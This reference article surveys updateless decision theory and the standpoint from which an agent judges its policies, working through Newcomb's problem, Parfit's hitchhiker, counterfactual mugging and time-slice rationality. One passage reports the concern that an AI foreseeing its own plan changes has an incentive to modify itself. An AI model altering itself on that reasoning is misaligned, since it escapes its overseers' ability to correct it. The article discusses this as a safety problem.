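# Updatelessness and precommitment points: from what standpoint an agent judges its choices, and whether an AI takes that standpoint from its principal

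## Predictors, policies and commitments

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between courses of action, should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. On most accounts, the agent uses all its evidence to pick the act with the best prospects. An updateless agent instead follows the complete rule of conduct that looked best from some earlier or less informed standpoint, even where its present evidence favours another act. The precommitment point is that standpoint, the state of information from which the agent compares its possible rules. The agent need never have made a real commitment there. "Precommitment point" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term; writers on the subject speak of the prior, of an epistemic position, or of what an earlier self would have committed to.

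The question applies to artificial intelligence because other parties can read a program, copy it and predict what it will do, so a program may actually face the situations that philosophers invented for people. Someone else also chooses the program's decision procedure and, knowingly or not, the standpoint from which it judges its acts.

### Newcomb's problem and three readings of "if"

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced philosophers to a puzzle that he named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.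 Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take both nearly always get $1,000, while people who take only one nearly always get $1 million.

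Both camps agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The agent needs to know how likely the opaque box is to be full *if* it takes one box and how likely *if* it takes two, but "if" can be read in more than one way.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as conditioning. To condition on a piece of evidence E is to throw out every possibility in which E is false and rescale the rest so that their probabilities again add up to one. In symbols, P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). The EDT agent conditions on its own act, as though the act were a piece of news, and picks the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which gives:

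- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box, by a wide margin.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent holds fixed whatever its act does not cause. The prediction has already been made, so the chance of a full box is the same number p whichever act the agent considers. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the CDT agent takes both boxes whatever the value of p.

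One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so clever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal theorists' usual answer, that the predictor rewards irrational people and that this does not make them rational. A causal theorist can also concede that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, while still holding that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. This means judging the disposition separately from the act it produces, and much of the later dispute is about whether that separation is defensible.

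Yudkowsky and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a third reading, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would follow if that function gave a different output. Two working calculators must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator, so when the agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. It calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it one-boxes.

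EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone modelling the agent. In the much-disputed smoking lesion case, a lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On the standard treatment, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT or FDT agent smokes because neither the act nor the decision function influences the lesion. FDT is also incomplete, because nobody has a general method for working out what would change if a function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

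### A debt in the city

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without seeing what is in the opaque box. The agent has no such uncertainty in the next two cases, and EDT and CDT then agree.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles is a stranger who could take him home, and he offers her a large reward, payable on arrival. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for him. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not do it. She can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night.

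Decision theorists now use a starker version, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a traveller is dying in the desert, and her death would be a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy.

Once she has arrived, she conditions on what she now knows, which rules out the possibilities in which she dies in the desert. She then has to choose between having $1,000 and not having it. A CDT agent keeps the money because paying causes nothing good. An EDT agent keeps it because, given that she is already safe, learning that she had paid would be bad news. Any updateful agent, meaning one that chooses the act with the highest expected value given everything it now knows, reasons this way if it cares only about its own losses.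 A traveller who foresees this reasoning therefore cannot honestly promise to pay.

The calculation is different at the roadside. If the driver errs equally often about payers and non-payers, a traveller who will pay on arrival faces an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A traveller who will not pay faces an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. At this point, she would willingly commit herself to paying if she could.

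Some people feel that she should pay out of gratitude or because she gave her word. Transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Gary Drescher, removes those motives. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor has put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing B full. The agent sees that B is full. CDT and EDT agents take the extra $1,000, and an FDT agent leaves it.

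Yudkowsky and Soares treat Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem as the same problem, because in each, someone gives a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to an agent they expect to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the vividness or moral overtones of the desert case. The payoffs match, but one difference matters for the precommitment point. The traveller knows the terms while the driver is still deciding, so she could have committed herself then. The agent facing the boxes may first hear of the predictor after the prediction has been made, in which case there was no earlier opportunity to commit.

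### Policies and priors

A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Transparent Newcomb has two possible observations (B full, B empty) and two acts, which makes four policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, they compare as follows.

| If B is full, take | If B is empty, take | Expected payoff before looking | Payoff once B turns out full |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | both | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
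| B only | B only | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both | both | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| both | B only | $10,010 | $1,001,000 |

In the first money column, the chance of a full box varies with the policy. A causal theorist would allow that only for a policy the agent settles before the prediction. On that assumption, the same four rules rank in opposite orders in the two columns, which differ only in one piece of information.

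The probabilities behind the first column are the agent's prior, meaning those it assigns before taking a given body of evidence into account. An agent therefore has different priors relative to different bodies of evidence. The agent facing the boxes had one prior when it walked into the room and a less informed one years earlier, and the two may favour different policies.

In symbols, where x is the observation, a an act and π a policy, an updateful agent picks the a that maximises E[U | x, a]. An updateless agent picks the π that maximises E[U | π], with x left out, and then performs π(x), the act which that policy pairs with what it has in fact seen. Most of the time the two procedures lead to the same act, and it is worth seeing why. The value of a policy from the earlier standpoint is a sum over observations:

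E[U | π] = Σₓ P(x | π) · E[U | x, π]

Ordinarily, the weather does not depend on what an agent would do if it rained, so P(x | π) is the same for every policy. The outcome on a rainy day also does not depend on what the agent would have done on a dry one. Each term can then be maximised separately, and the best policy is to take the best act for each observation. Predictors break the first condition. How likely the agent is to see a full box depends on what it would do on seeing one, and how likely the traveller is to see the city depends on what she would do there. In other cases, such as the counterfactual mugging, the second condition fails because the outcome after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.

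When the two procedures diverge, an updateful agent is dynamically inconsistent. It prefers one plan beforehand and departs from it later, although nothing unforeseen has happened. The guide to updateless decision theory on LessWrong, the forum where the programmer Wei Dai published his original proposal in 2009, describes a test for this inconsistency. The agent gets a chance to commit early, and the test is whether it ever strictly prefers a choice other than the one it would make in the moment.

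A more familiar kind of inconsistency, from economics, occurs when a person's tastes change as a reward gets closer. Someone may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but take the $100 once the year has passed. The traveller, by contrast, values her life and her money in the city exactly as she did in the desert. Only her information has changed, in a way she fully expected. The LessWrong guide describes this as a safety problem for AI, because a system that foresees that it will depart from its plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

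### Tying one's hands and making up one's mind

Precommitment means trying to fix a later choice in advance, and the method matters a good deal. An external commitment changes what the later self will face. The traveller might sign a contract with a $5,000 penalty for non-payment, or strap on a device that injures her if she keeps the money. If she were a program, she might have her code altered so that it hands over the money without further deliberation. Under the contract, even a thoroughly updateful agent pays, because paying is now cheaper.

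Forming an intention does not change the later options or their payoffs. Parfit considered whether the traveller could simply decide, in the desert, to pay, and rejected the idea: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* recounts, isolates the difficulty. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes one day of illness and no lasting harm. Nobody has to drink it to collect, and the rules forbid side bets and hypnotists. Most people would gladly drink it for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will already have been paid or withheld, so drinking will gain nothing, and a clear-headed person who sees this at midnight will struggle to form the intention.

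Talk of "binding oneself" can blur the difference between having an extra option and having extra willpower, which Meacham (2010) distinguishes in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The extra option is an act that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan, while an agent with extra willpower carries out whatever it has planned. Only the extra option helps an agent that sticks to standard decision theory. If the agent's plan agrees with the theory, it would have acted that way without extra willpower. If the plan conflicts with the theory, carrying it out means abandoning the theory.

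The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that a bound agent is no longer deciding anything when it pays. It executes a plan like an automaton, so a rational agent may end up one-boxing without ever rationally deciding to. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, made a similar distinction in reply to David Gauthier, who had argued that it is rational to act on an advantageous disposition. Parfit imagines being on a desert island with a companion who makes threats. To avoid becoming the companion's slave, he turns himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit says it was rational to acquire the disposition but would be absurd to act on it now. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this distinction. They hold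 that whatever it is rational to precommit to, it is also rational to do without the precommitment.

Schwarz also warns against binding oneself before knowing which problems will come up. In his Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the opaque box only for agents who would *two*-box in the original problem. Every sensible agent takes both boxes in the Revenge, but those committed to one-boxing in the original leave with $1,000, while two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think the Revenge any more far-fetched than the original. A commenter on his post replied that people reward trustworthiness every day, while demons who punish it are rare. That seems right about human dealings, but by appealing to frequencies the commenter concedes Schwarz's point that the value of a commitment depends on the probabilities the agent holds when making it.

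### Two questions that are easy to run together

Disputes about these cases often mix the question of which "if" to use in judging an act (causal, evidential or functional) with the question of what state of information to judge it from. *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (riceissa, 2019) treats these as separate dimensions and adds a third, whether the agent searches over single acts or whole policies. CDT and EDT in their standard forms are updateful, and so is timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's that shares FDT's functional "if". Under FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, the agent varies the output of its decision function and does not condition on what it has observed when it weighs the results. This definition includes an answer to both questions, so someone who accepts or rejects FDT whole may not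 notice that they have taken two positions.

The two-box problem shows how each question works alone. In the original version, where the opaque box is still closed, an EDT agent and a CDT agent have the same information but choose differently, only because they interpret the "if" differently. In the transparent version, an EDT agent's choice can depend on when it is asked. It will commit to taking one box before it looks, but it takes both once it sees the million.

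The answers also affect each other. A CDT agent offered the same commitment will accept only if the offer comes before the prediction, because only then can the commitment cause the box to be full. An EDT agent will accept at any time until it looks in the box. In Meacham's extreme case, the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, so a CDT agent can never commit in time. This reference is about the second question, the state of information from which an agent judges its choices, and it discusses the "if" where it changes the answer.

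## How the precommitment point decides which possibilities count

A precommitment point affects a choice through the probabilities that go with it. Let K stand for everything the agent takes as known at that point. The expected utility of a policy π is then:

V(π) = Σ P(outcome | K, π) · U(outcome)

The agent follows the policy that scores highest. If K includes its actual observation x, every branch (course of events) in which the agent would have seen something else has probability zero, and the calculation reduces to the updateful one, E[U | x, a]. If K leaves x out, those branches keep their weight, but the payoffs are the same as when K includes x.

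An updateless agent must compare whole policies without conditioning on x. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that comparing policies does not help an agent that still conditions on x, because conditioning has already ruled out the other branches. Ignoring x without comparing policies also fails, as Wei Dai found with his first version of updateless decision theory (UDT 1.0). LessWrong's guide to *updateless decision theory* gives an example. An agent sees how a coin landed and asks for $10 or $20, but gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.0 agent weighs one act at a time, so if it expects that it would have asked for $10 had the coin landed the other way, it asks for $10. Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses both answers together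 and asks for $20 either way.

An agent that compares policies can always choose one that responds to every observation exactly as an updateful agent would. But Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always do what the best policy requires.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised the case that separates the two procedures most sharply. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of this after the toss and will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of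 the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which rules out paying to benefit a copy of oneself in a parallel world.

Let h be the probability of heads given K. A policy of paying is then worth

h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Before the toss, h is 0.5 and paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950. Once the agent has conditioned on tails, h is zero and paying is worth −$100. The break-even value is 1/101, so paying comes out ahead from any standpoint that gives heads a chance of even one per cent.

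In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller has already been driven out of the desert when she pays the driver, whereas an agent that pays Omega has received nothing and never will. One commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said the money would have been the agent's if the agent were a payer. Anyone in that position would wish to be a payer. Another commenter replied that the coin had already landed and there would be no second round. The two agree on the payoffs and disagree only about whether the heads branch should still count.

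A third commenter gave a more everyday version. A sweepstake sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Do you owe him $100? Several people thought so, and one reasoned that the ticket had been worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But Bob is a friend you would like to encourage, and he would presumably have given you the prize without first predicting whether you would repay him. The example makes it feel natural to judge the ticket by its value at purchase, partly because it brings back motives that Nesov had removed.

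### Moving the point along a timeline

Suppose Omega scans the agent to predict it, then tosses the coin, then announces the result. The LessWrong guide applies both standard theories to this sequence, assuming the agent is sure it is not a simulation. The table gives the value of committing to pay at each stage.

| Precommitment point | Chance of heads | Value of paying, EDT | Value of paying, CDT |
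|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 0.5 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| After the scan, before the toss | 0.5 | $4,950 | −$50 |
| After the toss, before looking | 0.5 | $4,950 | −$50 |
| After seeing tails | 0 | −$100 | −$100 |

Tossing the coin does not change the table. Even after the coin has landed, an EDT agent that has not seen the result still considers heads and tails equally likely, so it still accepts the commitment.

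The CDT agent changes its mind at the scan, just as it turns down a late commitment in Newcomb's problem. It still considers heads possible, but it treats the $10,000 as already settled, so it sees the commitment as only an even chance of losing $100. A branch can therefore stop mattering to an agent either because the agent learns that it did not happen or because the agent comes to think, given how it interprets "if", that its policy makes no difference there.

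Meacham's predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, so nothing the agent does can causally affect it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that even in a case like this, where the prediction is based on the agent's genes, a causal theorist could favour one-boxing by imagining the agent choosing its own genes before it existed. For a causal theorist, the best plan "beforehand" therefore depends on how long beforehand, which has to be specified.

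In the mugging, the probability of 0.5 also depends on what the agent knows. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where this number comes from. It is the probability for someone who knows that Omega exists and has tossed a fair coin, but not how the coin fell. A less informed agent would also have to consider predictors that reward different behaviour. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability q and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and refusing is worth q × $10,000, so refusing is better once q is above about 0.33.

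A commenter in the same thread objected that No-mega is irrelevant because Omega has appeared. Another replied that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on Omega's appearance. The first commenter includes Omega's arrival in K, and the second leaves it out. Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which a predictor enriches two-boxers, raises the same difficulty for commitments made before anyone knows which predictor is coming. Calling an agent *updateless* therefore doesn't specify what it should choose, since, as the 2023 post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* notes, what the idea requires depends on which perspective one treats as the earlier one.

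### What else an agent can leave out

So far the missing information has been an observation, which the agent usually lacked at some earlier time. Other kinds of information are harder to match to a time when the agent lacked them.

One kind of possibility concerns who or where the agent is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give tails a probability of 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

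Suppose that at each waking she can buy a $6 ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, the expected value of always buying is 0.5 × (−$6) + 0.5 × 2 × $4 = $1. A thirder who wakes values each ticket at (2/3 × $10) − $6, or about 67 cents, and buys. A halfer values it at −$1 and refuses, if she counts only what the purchase causes at that waking. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) proves that in additive games, where the payouts from separate wakings add up, a thirder using CDT always maximises the payout expected on Sunday, while a halfer sometimes does not. He does not think this settles which belief is correct, and he shows that outside additive games a strange choice may have nothing to do with the agent's beliefs.

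On Sunday, Beauty does not need to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders, because she knows how many tickets each policy will buy on each outcome and does not have to work out which waking this is. That is one reason *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of players who forget, favours the standpoint before the game for AI systems and teams. A player who judges from its current position needs beliefs about that position even if its own policy ensures that it never gets there, and the formula for those beliefs can then require dividing by zero.

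Agents can also ignore facts they have worked out by reasoning, which is called logical updatelessness. In a variant of the mugging, Omega bets on a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent may once have been unsure of the digit, but the digit could never have been different. In the comments on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, the post's author says that ignoring empirical information fits well with modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, but that it is unclear which metaphysics would support ignoring logical facts.

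It is harder still to decide whether a possibility should count when the agent has only just thought of it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, work through a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or "dare" to keep going. Alice's opponent moves first, but predicts her policy perfectly and responds sensibly to it. If she would dare whatever happens, the opponent swerves and she loses nothing. If she would swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she loses 1. Always daring is therefore her best policy. Then she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers might dare no matter what. If she dares against such a driver, they crash and she loses 10. If she ought to have given such drivers a probability of p from the start, her expected loss is 10p if she always dares and 1 if she swerves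 when the opponent dares. She should therefore have planned to swerve if p is above 1/10.

A "closed-minded" agent, in their terms, keeps to the original plan and ignores the new idea. An "open-minded" agent takes the new possibility into account and works out the prior it should have had at "time 0", the moment from which it judges its policies. It still does not condition on having seen the opponent dare. Alice never occupied this revised standpoint, which combines the evidence she had at the start with a concept she acquired later.

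Alice can't find p by ordinary conditioning, because she had no earlier probability for the new hypothesis to rescale. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers have a well-developed account of how beliefs should respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how they should respond to new possibilities. So calling a precommitment point "earlier" describes only part of it. Two agents can both judge from "the start of the game" and still disagree, because one includes a calculation or a hypothesis that the other leaves out.

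### Six theories from two choices

MacDermott and colleagues treat the standpoint and the meaning of "if" as separate dimensions. They represent a problem as a graph with one node for the agent's act, D, and another for the rule that produces it, which can be written R. An accurate prediction depends on R, because a predictor who foresees how an agent would respond to a full box has foreseen part of its rule. An updateful theory evaluates D given the observation x, while an updateless theory evaluates R without conditioning on x. In their notation, do(D) means setting D from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes.

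- Evidential theories condition: E[U | D, x] if updateful, E[U | R] if updateless.
- Causal theories intervene: E[U | do(D), x] if updateful, E[U | do(R)] if updateless.
- Functional theories also intervene, but in a model where changing what a program outputs changes it wherever the program runs.

They apply the resulting six theories to Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the last, an agent and an opponent running the same code must each cooperate or defect. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

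| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent problem, the standpoint alone decides the answer. All three updateful theories recommend taking both boxes, and all three updateless theories recommend taking one. Updateless CDT recommends one box because the agent's rule causes the prediction, assuming the standpoint comes before the predictor examines the agent. The same formulas give the same split in the mugging, where the three updateless theories recommend paying Omega.

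The standpoint makes no difference in the twin dilemma, because neither player observes anything before choosing. Only agents that follow causal theories defect. Resetting one machine's program by hand would not change the other's, so a CDT agent takes its twin's choice as given and gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the twin does. An FDT agent treats both machines as running the same computation, so it compares a payoff of 2 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, and cooperates.

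EDT and updateful FDT have identical rows, but they differ in a blackmail case. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly sends a demand for $100 million if and only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent receives the demand, along with an explanation of all this. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and $100 million is less than $150 million. MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to refuse, because paying has no influence on whether there is a scandal.

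The EDT agent would also refuse if it judged from before the message arrived. A policy of paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, because the agent loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest. A policy of refusing loses only the $0.6 million expected from the scandal itself. An agent judging from the earlier standpoint pays in the mugging but refuses here, so updatelessness does not always favor paying.

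Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, appears to belong with updateful FDT, although MacDermott and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously published an updateful variant of FDT. Both timeless decision theory and UDT tell an agent to act as it would have committed itself to act, but the timeless theory bases that commitment on everything the agent has observed so far, while UDT leaves those observations out. Both recommend taking one box in the original Newcomb problem. When Omega announces tails, the UDT agent pays, but the timeless agent refuses because its imagined commitment already takes tails into account.

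EDT, CDT and FDT also differ in how an agent could learn what it needs to know. For EDT, it could watch similar agents and record what they do and how they fare. For CDT, it would need a randomised trial that assigned acts to similar agents or, in the updateless version, assigned whole decision rules. For FDT, it would need to know what happens when a program's output changes everywhere at once, and no one has described an experiment that would show this. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in cases whose coherence is doubtful, such as the smoking lesion.

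*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has a similar aim. Its agents condition a Bayesian model of the world on their own acts, which lets them take account of similar agents without a theory of logical counterfactuals. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes scoring each decision theory by what would happen if a whole population followed it, for instance because schools taught it. Under certain assumptions, his own "personal decision theory" scores best. It tells agents to maximise their counterfactual utility according to a subjective model.

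### Reaching the best prior policy from inside the prediction

Soares and Fallenstein remark that an updateless agent acts, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it was making a real observation or was only part of someone's prediction. Cooper and colleagues take this idea literally. They ask whether an ordinary CDT agent, which judges single acts from its current standpoint, could arrive at the policy that looks best beforehand because it thinks it may be inside the predictor's simulation.

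In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. Purely causal reasoning therefore favors one-boxing, by an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same reasoning applies to the mugging. Suppose Omega runs a simulation only when the coin lands heads, to find out how the agent would respond to tails. An agent that hears "tails" is then as likely to be the simulation as the real agent, and paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. The heads branch counts again because the agent no longer trusts the announcement. *Disentangling four motivations* points out that this violates the puzzle's assumption that Omega is honest.

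The method also depends on the agent's beliefs about where it is. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is only 75% accurate, and model her as tossing a coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, both take one box.

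The thirder and the halfer choose differently if the transparent box holds $400,000. Judged beforehand, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. For the thirder, one-boxing gains 1/3 × $1,000,000 and costs 2/3 × $400,000, a net gain of about $67,000. For the halfer, it gains 1/4 × $1,000,000 and costs 3/4 × $400,000, a net loss of $50,000. So the thirder one-boxes, which was the best policy beforehand, and the halfer two-boxes.

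Cooper and colleagues show how far this extends by describing each predictor or twin as a function from the agent's probabilities of acting to the other party's. Some functions match a finite number of simulations exactly, and simulations can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. If the function is differentiable, a generalised form of thirding makes the best prior policy one that CDT can endorse, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in acting differently on any single occasion.

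CDT may also endorse worse policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who tends to do what Dorothea would do. Theodora's cooperation counts only if she cooperates on two separate wakings. Dorothea can model each waking as a majority vote among three simulations of herself, with Theodora following the majority five times in six. CDT then endorses three policies. Cooperating with probability 0.88 has an expected utility of about 2.19, the best available. Always defecting gives about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 gives about 1.68, the worst any policy can produce. An agent reasoning from inside the situation would need a reason beyond CDT to choose 0.88. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) reports the same pattern among forgetful players. The policies that CDT and thirding endorse there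 are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, which a policy can meet without being the best.

*Disentangling four motivations* also raises practical doubts about the simulations. A predictor might run only a crude model of a very capable agent, and the model might choose differently. Or it might simulate an agent that reasons the same way but has other goals, such as wanting staplers instead of paperclips. A CDT agent inside that simulation would have no reason to help the paperclip-maker.

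Cooper and colleagues also prove that if the other party's behaviour can jump in response to a tiny change in the agent's policy, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about the agent's location lead CDT to the best prior policy. They count beliefs as reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. An updateless agent needs no such beliefs, because it compares the policies directly.

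## The view that an agent should act on present evidence and bind itself only from now on

An agent that can see the million in transparent Newcomb knows that taking both boxes will leave it $1,000 richer than taking one. The hitchhiker, once she is safe in the city, knows that she will be richer if she keeps her money. The case for updateful choice begins here, because it would seem odd to call either of them irrational for acting on what they know. The philosopher William MacAskill turns this into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option would give you, choose the best one. An updateless agent breaks this rule whenever it pays Omega, and in MacAskill's Bomb case FDT tells an agent to break it even though doing so will kill the agent.

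The usual objection is that agents who follow this rule can foresee that they will end up poorer or, in Parfit's hitchhiker case, dead in the desert. Defenders of updateful choice therefore have to explain how a loss can be foreseeable even though no one has reasoned badly. The most developed explanation treats the agent at different times as different reasoners.

### One person, many deciders

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), treats a person at different moments much as he would treat different people. He holds that what you ought to believe at one time doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should count just as your beliefs about anyone else's do. The past still matters, but only through its effects on your present mind. In *Using reason, again and again*, an MIT profile of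 him, he calls the time slice the "locus of rationality".

One of Hedden's arguments uses a teleporter that scans a woman in New York, vaporises her body and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from its evidence without settling that dispute. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity. Similar cases are ordinary for software, which people copy all the time.

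His other argument is that being rational means thinking sensibly given your perspective, and your perspective is your present mental state. He borrows a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which a coin toss sends you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, the guardians replace your memory of the trip with a false memory of the mountains. If you go by the mountains, you are rightly certain of this on the road, but once you arrive you should be only 50% confident, because you would have the same memory either way.

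The standard objection is that a bookie can take money from a person whose successive selves don't coordinate. In Hedden's example, you think E is 50% likely, and that H is 75% likely if E is true. But if you learn E, you will give H only 65%. A bookie offers you two bets now, and a third later if E turns out to be true.

| | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
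| Bet 2 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Bet 3 | not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks exactly fair when the bookie offers it, so an extra cent is enough to make you accept. You then lose $5, minus a cent or two, whatever happens.

Hedden replies that this is a prisoner's dilemma between two selves. Each prefers to take its own bets whatever the other does, but both would rather that neither bet than that both do. When two prisoners both defect, we don't usually conclude that either was irrational, or that the pair was. Judging two selves differently assumes that they form a single decision-maker, which is the point in dispute. He grants that your selves care about each other, while prisoners may not. But the two selves here want the same thing and conflict only because they disagree about which bets will pay.

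Schwarz, a causal decision theorist, takes a similar position. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (EDC, chs. 7 and 8), he rejects the principle that your successive choices should add up to an optimal plan, because you control only your present choice. The main published reply to Hedden, Abelard Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), defends norms that extend over time by arguing that they govern processes. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden concedes that processes such as reasoning might be subject to requirements, provided these derive from more basic requirements on single moments. You might be required in this way to finish a calculation properly, but it is hard to see how the hitchhiker would be required to pay.

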